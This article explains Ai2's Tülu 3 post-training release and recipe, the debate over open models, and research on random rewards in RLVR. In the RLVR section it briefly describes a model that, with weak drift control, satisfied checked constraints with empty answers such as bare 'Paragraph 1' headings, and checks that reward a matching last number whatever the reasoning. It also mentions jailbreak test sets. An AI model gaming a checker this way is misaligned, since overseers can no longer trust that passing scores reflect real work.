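# Tülu 3 and the case for fully open post-training recipes

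## What Tülu 3 released and what stayed closed

Tülu 3 is a family of language models released in November 2024 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Ai2 started from Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 models and trained them further to turn them into assistants. Many groups had done this before, but Ai2 also published its training data, code, settings and tests so that other people could repeat, change or study the process. The first models had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and a version with 405 billion followed in early 2025. Their scores were strong for 2024, but newer open models have since passed them, and Tülu 3 is now of interest mainly for the published data, code, settings and tests.

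### From a base model to an assistant

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces probabilities for what comes next. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how the function behaves, and anyone with the weights and a big enough computer can run the model. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that its predictions improve. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot of language and facts but hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. If someone types in a complaint about a broken boiler, it may continue with the next post in a forum thread, because such complaints tend to appear in forums.

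Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and it gives the model its skills, manners and safety behaviour. Tülu 3 uses three methods in sequence. The first is supervised finetuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate those answers. The second is preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one answer better. Ai2 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely without needing a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers. The third is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes rewarded answers more likely. In Ai2's version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program gives the reward only if the answer passes a check, such as matching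 the known solution to a maths problem.

### Degrees of openness

People call very different things "open". A model has open weights if outsiders can download the trained parameters, whatever else the developer withholds. Outsiders can run and finetune Llama 3.1, for example, but the European Open Source AI Index, which grades AI releases component by component, found no documentation of the data Meta used for pretraining or post-training.

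Open-source AI is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, settled on a definition for AI in October 2024. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable in practice, the developer must also provide the parameters, the complete training code, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". A developer may hold back data that it cannot lawfully share, but must describe where the data came from and how it was selected and filtered. The OSPO Alliance's January 2025 slides, *The Open Source AI Definition*, list Ai2's OLMo models among the examples of open-source AI and Llama among those that do not comply.

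In a fully open post-training recipe, the developer releases the model's weights together with the post-training data, code, settings, evaluations and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The recipe doesn't have to include the pretraining data, so it can start from a base model that has only open weights, as Tülu 3 does.

It helps to think of these as points on a scale. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access:

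- fully closed, like DeepMind's Gopher, which only its developer could study;
- staged release, as when OpenAI put out GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months;
- hosted access, through an interface on the developer's own servers;
- access through an API, a channel through which other people's programs can query the model;
- downloadable;
- fully open, like the BLOOM model that more than a thousand researchers built in public.

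The last two levels differ in whether the developer withholds components such as the training data. Solaiman sorted the components into access to the model itself, material for analysing its risks (training data, evaluation results, information about the people who gave feedback) and material for replicating it (training code, configuration settings, a technical paper). The paper's survey of release trends covered base models but not finetuned ones. A finetuned model can occupy two levels at once. Tülu 3's post-training is close to fully open, while its base model is at the downloadable level, and Meta requires people to give their contact details and accept its licence before downloading it.

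In a later talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman pointed out that an open-weight model can still be unusable for people who lack the computing power or skills to run it. This is especially relevant to a model with 405 billion parameters.

### Open post-training before November 2024

Nathan Lambert, the first-named author of Tülu 3, told the history of open post-training in the launch post on the newsletter Interconnects, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, November 2024). He had also worked on two of the models in that history, Zephyr and Tülu 2.

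In the months after ChatGPT appeared, open groups produced Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and Dolly. They usually took a limited number of human-written examples, had a language model generate many more in the same style, and finetuned Meta's original LLaMA on the result. Testing was informal, and Lambert described the benchmark as "fully vibes". Progress then slowed. OpenAI had credited much of ChatGPT's success to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and the assistant trains against the reward model's scores. Many people outside the leading companies doubted that they needed RLHF. They also could not easily pay for it, as Lambert put the data budgets at between $100,000 and $1 million.

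DPO, published in May 2023, greatly reduced the compute needed for preference tuning, but no influential model used it until that autumn, when Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 showed that it worked well. Lambert attributed their success to a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. One setting had held up progress for half a year, which illustrates why people in this field care about published settings.

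Open recipes then stalled again. Zephyr and Tülu 2 both relied on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset of about 60,000 samples, and a year later it was still arguably the best available to open groups. Meanwhile, Meta's report on Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's on Nemotron described post-training as a large process with many stages. Meta had about 200 people working on it, according to Lambert. Companies outlined this work but didn't release the data. Chatbot Arena, a website, ranked models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. By Ai2's count, none of its top 50 models had public post-training data as of 20 November 2024.

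Lambert called Tülu 3 the first fully open recipe for "frontier model post-training". The word "frontier" matters because Tülu 2 had already come with its data and code. Tülu 3 was new because its published recipe aimed to match what a large company had done with the same base models. Ai2's target was Meta's own assistant versions of Llama 3.1, which it reported beating on average at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

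### The release, item by item

For each model size, Ai2 published checkpoints from after SFT, DPO and RLVR, along with a reward model. Outsiders can start from any checkpoint and replace the later stages, or find out at which stage a behaviour appeared. For example, according to Ai2's model card, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 93.1 on six safety tests after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. Someone with only the final model could not measure this drop or run experiments on the DPO stage, where most of it occurred.

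Ai2 released the main SFT mix, which holds about 939,000 examples according to its list *Tulu 3 datasets*. A researcher who sees the model refuse a harmless request can search the mix for similar refusals, remove them, retrain and see what changes. Ai2 also released its new component datasets separately, so people can reuse the data for a single skill.

The released preference data shows which answer was preferred and which was rejected for each prompt. The 8-billion and 70-billion models have separate mixes because part of each mix is on-policy, meaning that it includes answers written by the model being trained. Lambert put the scale at more than 300,000 prompts, at least five times that of UltraFeedback. Readers can use the data to count how often the preferred answer is the longer or more flattering one.

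The RLVR prompts are maths problems with known answers and instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. The checking code is also public, so outsiders can look for answers that pass the check but shouldn't, or write a check for a new skill.

**Training code and settings.** The open-instruct repository contains the code for SFT, DPO and RLVR and, according to Ai2's project page, the other algorithms the team considered. The model card lists the settings for the final stage, including the learning rate (3 × 10⁻⁷) and the number of training episodes (100,000). With the code and settings, other groups can rerun a stage as Ai2 ran it and then change one thing at a time.

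**Evaluation code.** Scores depend on how a test words its prompts and how it extracts the answer from the model's reply, and Ai2 published its choices for both in a repository named OLMES. On the model card, Meta's 70-billion-parameter assistant scores 73.8 on a reasoning test called BigBenchHard, while Nvidia's Nemotron, a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, scores 0.7. Further training is unlikely to have removed all the model's reasoning ability. More likely, Nemotron's style of answering doesn't match the test's way of reading answers, which would lower its average in the comparison. People can use the published code to check this explanation.

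Ai2 released its tools for decontamination, which means removing training examples that overlap with test questions. A model that has seen the questions will score too well. Others can use the tools to check the Tülu 3 data for overlap and to screen their own datasets.

The technical report explains how the team chose its data and methods, and it includes experiments that did not help. Ai2 said one reason for publishing was to let other groups learn which approaches fail as well as which succeed.

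### What stayed closed

The largest gap is Llama 3.1's pretraining data, which Meta has not released and Ai2 never had. The model card lists web pages, books and code only as likely parts of the corpus. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *Tülu* (2026) credits Ai2 for its training code and documentation but describes the base model as "irrevocably closed".

Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data, which limits what outsiders can conclude from the open part of Tülu 3. If the model repeats a false claim or shows a political slant, a researcher can search the post-training data for the cause, but can't search the pretraining data if nothing turns up. Similarly, Ai2's decontamination tools can show that the post-training data contains no test questions, but nobody outside Meta can show that they were also absent from Llama's pretraining data.

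The second gap is that closed models helped produce the synthetic data. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote many of the new prompts and answers in the SFT mix, and also judged which answers in the preference data were better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote coding examples. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, a senior author of Tülu 3, said of the 405-billion-parameter version, "We don't leverage any closed datasets", as quoted in a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Ai2 releases Tülu 3, a fully open-source model*. That is accurate for the datasets, which anyone can read, but outsiders cannot examine the models that produced them. They can see that GPT-4o rated one answer above another but cannot study why, and any bias in its ratings became part of the training signal. Regenerating the data would also depend on OpenAI and Anthropic keeping the same versions available.

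### Licences

Because Tülu 3 modifies Llama 3.1, its weights carry Meta's Llama licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute the models free of charge, with conditions. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out needs separate permission from Meta. Anyone who redistributes the model must display "Built with Llama", and the name of any model derived from it must begin with "Llama", which is why the files have names like Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B. The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs. Ai2's preference data contains such outputs, so the rule arguably applies to models trained on that data, even if they contain no Llama weights.

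The licence also includes Meta's acceptable-use policy, which forbids military uses, the operation of critical infrastructure, fraud and the creation of malicious code, among other things. The policy has no general exception for research, so a security researcher who wants to test whether a finetuned Tülu 3 will write malware should probably read it first.

Ai2 adds that the models are intended for research and education. Some of the training data came from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models, so those models' terms also apply. The SFT mix has an attribution licence (ODC-BY), but some of its datasets bar commercial use, so a company would have to check each one. OpenAI's terms may also matter to commercial users. Lambert noted that closed laboratories avoid training on GPT-4's outputs because those terms do not allow it.

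Tülu 3 405B does not appear to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, although the forum post suggested that it did. The definition requires parameters to be released under approved terms, and the Open Source Initiative, in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, rejected the Llama licences because they restrict who may use the models and for what. The definition also requires information about the training data, which is not public for Llama's pretraining. Ai2 could not fix either problem by publishing more of its own work; it needed a different base model. The model card accordingly presents Tülu 3 as one step towards fully open models like OLMo, whose pretraining data Ai2 also publishes.

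## How the Tülu 3 recipe works

The Tülu 3 paper describes how Ai2 first listed skills in which open recipes lagged (knowledge recall, reasoning, maths, coding, instruction following, general chat and safety) and picked public benchmarks for each. The team then collected prompts for those skills and trained the models in three stages, SFT, DPO and RLVR, using the benchmark scores to decide what to keep. The maths benchmarks include GSM8K, which contains school problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. AlpacaEval 2 tests chat by having a judge model compare each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

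### Collecting and writing prompts

Ai2 started with about 23 million prompts. Of these, 22 million came from a single maths dataset, and the team used only 50,000 of that dataset's prompts for SFT. Other prompts came from volunteers, paid experts and WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Ai2 checked the licence of each source and left out ShareGPT, a popular set of ChatGPT conversations, because the users who shared them had not agreed to their use in training.

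For skills with too little public data, Ai2 had GPT-4o write new prompts. A model given the same request thousands of times tends to repeat itself, so each request included one of about 250,000 short descriptions of a person, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. This produced roughly 220,000 maths problems, 35,000 coding problems and 30,000 instructions with verifiable constraints, known as "persona" prompts. Ai2 used IFEval's 25 constraint types, which later affected the results.

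The safety data contained about 111,000 prompts, including plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. It also contained requests that a model should decline or question for other reasons, such as missing information.

### Removing test questions

Ai2 then screened the prompts for overlap with its tests. It looked for runs of eight tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads) that occurred in both a training prompt and a test question. A test question counted as overlapping if the runs it shared with a single training prompt covered more than 50% of its tokens. A training dataset counted as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any one test.

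Ai2 had divided its tests into a development set, which guided its decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores the team did not examine until the models were finished. It dropped every training dataset that overlapped with an unseen test. If a dataset overlapped with a development test, Ai2 dropped it only if the model performed well enough without it, and otherwise removed just the matching prompts.

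This screening found serious problems in widely used data. Evol CodeAlpaca, a coding dataset, overlapped with 70.7% of the questions in HumanEval, a standard coding test. Ai2 removed the matching 3.5% of the dataset. The rule misses paraphrased questions. Lambert and colleagues tried comparing meanings instead of wording, but could not reliably tell a reworded test question from an ordinary question on the same subject.

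### Supervised finetuning

The SFT stage used 939,344 prompts with answers. Ai2 generally kept answers by people or strong models and had GPT-4o write the others. To decide how much of each kind of data to use, the team first trained separate models on data for one skill at a time, which gave a rough upper limit for each skill's score. It then combined the data and adjusted the mix to improve the weaker skills. Training the 8B model (8 billion parameters) took six hours on 32 GPUs, and the 70B model took 50 hours on 64.

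To find out what each part of the data contributed, Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B model several times with one part missing:

| Data removed | Average of 12 tests | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | |
| WildChat | 58.9 | AlpacaEval 2, from 12.4 to 7.5 |
| Persona data | 58.6 | IFEval, from 72.8 to 53.6 |
| Maths data | 58.2 | GSM8K, from 76.2 to 64.1 |
| Safety data | 58.0 | Safety, from 93.1 to 74.7 |

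There was no sign at this stage that safety training weakened the model's other skills. Without the safety data, the average score on the other eleven tests fell slightly, from 57.1 to 56.5. Ai2 also found that the harmless lookalike prompts helped stop the model from refusing safe requests.

Early models trained with Ai2's own code did worse than those trained with other setups, largely because of a fault in how a popular library averaged the training error. When the library processed a batch in pieces, a ten-word answer could count as much as a thousand-word one. Ai2 switched to summing the errors, which gives every token the same weight.

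### Preference tuning

To build the preference pairs, Ai2 randomly picked four models per prompt from a pool of more than 20 and had each write an answer. In part of the data, one answer in each pair came from the Tülu 3 SFT model, which made those pairs on-policy. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 used the answer with the highest mean rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the lower-rated answers. The final mixes contained 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model.

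Ai2 used a length-normalised form of DPO. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( β · r(y⁺) / |y⁺| − β · r(y⁻) / |y⁻| )

r(y) = log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model assigned to it. So r(y) is positive if DPO has made the answer more likely. |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that Ai2 set to 5. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability per token than the rejected one.

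Ordinary DPO does not divide by length. Because r(y) adds up a contribution from every token, long answers can then have an outsized effect. Human and AI judges also tend to favour long answers, and dividing by length helps counter that bias.

The settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. In one comparison, Lambert and colleagues started from an early SFT model that averaged 55.7. Length-normalised DPO raised the average to 57.3 with the best settings and lowered it to 46.8 with the worst. Ordinary DPO scored 55.2. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, scored 55.5 and needed far more compute. In a later test, PPO took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one.

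Adding new prompts improved performance, but when Ai2 expanded a dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 preference pairs by reusing the same prompts with different answers, the average score hardly changed. On-policy data raised the average, while persona preference data for maths and coding lowered it slightly. The choice of judge made little difference. Models scored 57.3 on average with GPT-4o's ratings and 57.2 with those of Llama 3.1 405B, so a group that wanted to avoid a closed judge could probably have done so with little loss in performance.

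During DPO, the 8B model's safety score fell most on Do-Anything-Now, a set of jailbreak prompts, dropping from 88.3 to 69.7. It fell further to 62.0 after RLVR. One possible reason for the drop during DPO is that GPT-4o did not rate the answers on harmlessness, so a helpful answer to a harmful request could be preferred. Ai2 did not test this explanation.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

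RLVR started from the DPO model and used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 from GSM8K's training set, 7,500 from MATH's, and 14,973 with constraints of the IFEval kind. Training maximises the average of

v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula, y is the model π's answer to the prompt x. The reward v(x, y) is α, which Ai2 set to 10, if a program verifies the answer, and 0 otherwise. The reference model π₀ is now the DPO model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the model's answers. It is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The constant β controls how strongly the formula penalizes this drift. Ai2 used 0.05 for the 8B and 405B models, but the Tülu 3 paper gives both 0.07 and 0.7 for the 70B model.

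Suppose the prompt is a school maths problem: a baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 75. How many are left? Ai2 places eight worked examples before the question to encourage step-by-step reasoning. The model writes that 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 75 = 21, and ends with "The answer is 21." The program extracts the last number and gives a reward of 10 because it matches the stored solution.

Suppose the model has become 55 times as likely as the DPO model to write this answer. The natural logarithm of 55 is about 4, so the penalty is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and the reward is 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. An answer that omits the subtraction and ends with 96 receives 0, minus its own penalty. An answer that reaches the limit of 2,048 tokens without finishing receives −10.

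PPO compares these results with the prediction of a value model, a separate network that estimates how much reward to expect. If the prediction was 6, 9.8 is better than expected, and PPO makes the tokens in that answer more likely and those in the wrong answer less likely. PPO also limits how much each update can change the probabilities. For the 8B model, each batch held 224 answers.

The program checks only the last number in the response. A model that reached 21 through faulty reasoning would still receive a reward of 10, and a model that ended a correct solution with "so 21 are left out of 96" would receive 0.

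RLVR improved each skill it targeted. The final 8B model's scores rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH and from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval. Some other runs scored higher on GSM8K or IFEval but did worse elsewhere. Ai2 also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verified rewards, but this made the results noisier.

Lower values of β allowed more drift, which usually reduced the average across all tests. At β = 0.01, some answers satisfied the constraints but had no meaningful content. Even at 0.1, when a user asked for the length of a pen in five paragraphs, the model wrote little more than "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on.

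Lambert and colleagues also tried two larger methods but left them out of the recipe. In online DPO, the model writes new pairs of answers during training and a reward model picks the better answer in each pair. After 200,000 episodes on maths problems, scores on GSM8K had improved little or not at all, and scores on MATH had fallen. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the best, and the whole pipeline runs again on the selected answers. The gains were too small to justify the computing required, and publicly available judges often struggled to pick the best answer.

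### Results on familiar and unseen tests

The averages on the development tests, in the paper's current tables, are:

| Size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Qwen 2.5 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B (Qwen: 7B) | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 | 66.5 |
| 70B (Qwen: 72B) | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.1 | 72.8 |

Most of the improvement after SFT came from DPO, and RLVR added almost nothing to the average benchmark score. Tülu 3 beats Llama 3.1 Instruct at both sizes. Qwen 2.5 Instruct beats Tülu 3 at the smaller size, although the paper's abstract says Tülu 3 surpasses it.

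The abstract matches an older set of scores, in which Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 57.8. Qwen's MATH score has since changed from 14.8 to 69.9, and Nemotron's BigBenchHard score from an implausible 0.7 to 78.5, so the testing method almost certainly caused both low scores. Revised scoring also explains why the 8B SFT model averages 60.6 here and 60.1 in the earlier experiments.

The 70B model's 2.1-point lead over Llama 3.1 Instruct also calls for some caution. Ai2 ran SFT on the 70B model three times, changing only the random seed, and kept the best run. The average scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, a range of 2.6 points, which is larger than the final lead.

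Tülu 3 outscored Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct on the tests that had guided Tülu 3's development, but Llama led on the unseen tests, by 51.3 to 47.2 at 70B and by 36.4 to 34.2 at 8B. Lambert and colleagues pointed out that Meta might have used some of these public tests while developing its models. That cannot explain Llama's lead at both sizes on IFEval-OOD and HREF, which Ai2 had newly built, although HREF used a Llama model as its main judge.

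Ai2 made IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution") to test whether models had learned to follow precise instructions in general or only the 25 types in IFEval. It contains 52 new constraints, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. Tülu 3 70B scored 83.2 on IFEval and 27.8 on IFEval-OOD, while Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 88.0 and 34.5. Ai2 concluded that models in general overfit to IFEval.

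The new constraints might be harder, so the gap alone isn't conclusive. The persona data experiment is better evidence. Removing that data lowered the 8B SFT model's IFEval score by 19.2 points, but its IFEval-OOD score went from 17.6 to 18.0. The model had learned the benchmark's constraints from the persona data without getting better at following new ones.

### The 405B model

In January 2025 Ai2 applied the recipe to Llama 3.1 405B. RLVR took 256 GPUs, 16 for generating answers and 240 for training. Ai2 used only MATH problems for RLVR because the model was already close to the ceiling on GSM8K and the instruction prompts had not helped much in early runs. The MATH score was 63.4 after SFT, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after RLVR, so nearly half of the gain from RLVR recovered what DPO had lost. Ai2 had to stop after 75 steps for lack of compute, and the score had not levelled off.

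Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) highlighted that RLVR improved MATH scores more at 405B than at 8B or 70B, where the gains were 1.7 and 0.7 points. But the runs differed in more than size, since the 405B model trained on MATH alone and began from a score that DPO had lowered, while the 70B model barely moved from its starting point during RLVR.

The announcement also claimed an advantage over DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model from the previous month. The lead was 4.8 points with the safety tests and 1.0 point without them. The safety tests mainly reward refusing harmful requests. Two of the six, WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest, come from the same research projects as two of Tülu 3's safety training sets. Ai2 had removed overlapping prompts but still trained its model on very similar requests.

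### The origin of RLVR and later recipes

The Tülu 3 paper coined the name RLVR, but related methods already existed, although the Latent Space podcast's page for *The RLVR Revolution* credits the paper with first proposing it. STaR, from 2022, had a model write out its reasoning and trained it on the attempts that reached the known answer. VinePPO, from 2024, used right-or-wrong rewards on GSM8K and MATH, and other groups had rewarded code that ran correctly. Lambert and colleagues cited this work, extended the idea from maths to instruction following, and made it one stage in training a general assistant.

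Reinforcement learning soon became a much larger part of post-training. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, trained mainly with large-scale RLVR. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without SFT, and used the result to seed reasoning behaviour. It then alternated SFT and reinforcement learning to produce R1. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, who worked on post-training at Ai2, said DPO had since disappeared from almost all leading recipes, with Ai2's Olmo 3 as an exception. Training answers also became much longer. In a course lecture, Lambert put the Tülu 3 SFT set at about 1 million prompts and 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 reasoning dataset, at 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens.

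In 2026 several developers began to train specialist models and distil them into one. Xiaomi introduced this version of the method in January with MiMo-V2-Flash, which used about six specialists in different domains. A general "student" model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities, token by token, towards those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten specialists each. According to Interconnects, developers made the change partly because mixing maths, coding and agent tasks in a single reinforcement learning run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others. Teams can also work on the specialists in parallel.

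In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) listed the latest GPT models among those that use the method, but Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, is closer to R1. The specialists still usually go through SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

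## The argument for publishing the whole recipe, and who has followed it

Lambert was arguing for fully open models before Tülu 3 came out. He made the case in pieces, across Interconnects posts and talks from October 2024 to November 2026. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's behaviour depends on the details of its training, so outsiders can't properly check or explain a result without the data, code and settings.
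2. Companies keep those details private, and open groups then spend years rediscovering methods that already exist.
3. Science, regulation and safety benefit when many independent people understand how developers make models.
4. Companies release only what suits their business, and they may stop at any time.
5. Independent groups should therefore publish whole recipes and keep them close to current practice.

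### Lambert's reasons

When Lambert left Ai2 in June 2026, he published *Farewell Ai2* on Interconnects and described the institute's best work as "research infrastructure". Ai2 could never investigate every interesting question about training by itself, and Lambert was pleased to find many graduate students at a leading university building on Olmo.

The claim about lost years comes from his own field. In *Why I build open language models*, published on Interconnects in October 2024, he estimated that open work on RLHF had been "up to years behind" the closed labs. His plan was to find out what those labs were doing, do the same, and share it. He called this "white rice research", meaning plain work, such as documentation and maintaining datasets, that other people need before they can do anything more exciting.

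The wider social benefits are harder to demonstrate. Lambert expects open models to spread power among more organisations and to let regulators examine systems without relying on companies to arrange access. He also wants scientists outside the industry to be able to explain AI to the public, as scientists have done with earlier technologies. These benefits are plausible, but the 2024 post gives no example of a regulator who has used an open model to examine a system.

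Lambert distrusted Meta's role in particular. He thought it was giving Llama away mainly to weaken its competitors, and he warned that it might stop. A reader who had worked at Google and Meta replied that even a partly open model makes it easier to build a fully open one. Tülu 3 supports both views, since it depended on Llama, whose pretraining data is closed.

### Who benefits from the argument

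Ai2 is a non-profit that raises money for open models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million, about half from each, to an Ai2 project to build open models for science. Nvidia has a commercial reason to help. As Lambert explained in November 2026, the company doesn't want power to concentrate in a few large customers who could design their own chips. He called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for open models in the United States.

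Lambert now directs Trillium Labs, a new non-profit for open post-training research, so his job also depends on persuading people that this research matters. According to the disclosures on Interconnects, since June 2026 he has been a paid adviser to Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, and Arcee AI, which builds open-weight models. He says he invests only in index funds.

These interests are a reason to look for evidence beyond the advocates' own statements. A dispute that began in 2025 provides some, although Lambert helped start it.

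### A test case: random rewards

RLVR is supposed to work because the program rewards correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Lambert and Hajishirzi, tested what happens when the program rewards something else. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight maths model from Alibaba, several times on the same problems, changing only the reward. They evaluated each trained version on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the original model scored 49.4%.

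| Which answers received a reward | Gain after 300 steps (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct ones | 29.1 |
| Those matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Any with a final answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, yet it produced a gain almost three-quarters as large as the gain from correct rewards. When the team set the probability of a reward to zero, the model didn't change, as expected.

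The team then repeated the experiment on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when trained on wrong answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards, and the OLMo 2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards. Two recently published training methods also worked on Qwen but often failed on other models. This was a problem because many papers on RLVR had tested their ideas mainly or only on Qwen.

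Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Scores also rose when the team encouraged code in other ways, such as by changing the prompt.

That leaves the question of how a random reward could encourage anything. The training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and so doesn't need a value model. For each token, it maximises

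min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here r is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and A measures how far the answer's reward was above or below the average for its group. With random rewards A averages zero, so without clipping the pushes up and down should cancel out. The clip function stops pushing a token's probability up once r passes 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping takes effect. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never applies to it. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argued that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which in Qwen's case included writing code.

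Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a less flattering explanation, that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. It completed none of the problems from a test published after Qwen2.5. The team then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, while training with random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

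This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memorisation explains the whole effect. Long sums differ in kind from the problems in MATH-500, so a behaviour that helps with one may not help with the other.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argued instead that random rewards can help an already strong model because most of its answers are correct, so training rarely reinforces a mistake. The paper dismissed contamination of its own training data because none of its datasets appeared among the sources Alibaba had listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But such a list can be incomplete, and one source can contain copies of another. By October 2026, a review of this research, *Checking the Checkers*, still considered the question open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

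If Alibaba had published the training data, researchers could have searched it for the MATH-500 problems and counted the examples of maths written as code. They could also have removed either kind of material and trained a small model without it. Instead they had to infer what was in the data from the model's behaviour.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of main pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into the next stage. The results differed, and the quality of the answers can't explain why, since both checkpoints trained on the same ones. Something in those 5 billion tokens probably changed how the model responds to training, and other researchers can look for it because Ai2 has published the data.

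The dispute supports Lambert's first premise but also shows that a post-training recipe is sometimes not enough. The likely causes lie in Qwen's earlier training, so publishing Alibaba's post-training data would not have resolved the dispute. Open weights were still useful, since Wu and colleagues needed only those to find the memorised problems.

### Commercial and legal objections

A company that has spent heavily on a recipe has an obvious reason not to give it to competitors. Lambert doesn't really dispute this. He expects closed models to remain common, but he argues that openness would move profits from a few large platforms to the many firms that build products on top of models. That may be good for the economy, but it gives the platforms no reason to publish. Companies are more likely to publish if they earn their money from something else, as Nvidia does from chips. Lambert said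 in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) that it isn't clear who will pay for the next generations of open models.

A delayed release might be a workable compromise. Leading recipes have changed so quickly that a year-old one is much less useful to a competitor, but researchers could still use it to explain the models it produced. However, a delayed release would do little to help open groups catch up.

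The legal objection is that publishing training data makes a developer easier to sue than one that used the same material but published nothing. An author who suspects that a company trained on a copyrighted book has a much simpler case if the book is in a searchable public dataset, as does someone whose personal information appears there. Open groups also have less data to work with as websites close their archives to AI training, which Lambert listed among Ai2's difficulties.

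Developers can reduce the risk by checking licences and leaving out doubtful sources, as Ai2 did with ShareGPT. They can also describe data they cannot lawfully share, which the Open Source Initiative's definition allows. But a description is a poor substitute when someone wants to know whether the data included a particular test question, as the argument over Qwen showed.

### The cost of keeping up

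Cost has become a more serious objection since 2024. In his November 2026 talk, Lambert showed estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing power. The share used for post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections. Because the two companies' total computing power also grew, the amount used for post-training and reinforcement learning rose far more than elevenfold.

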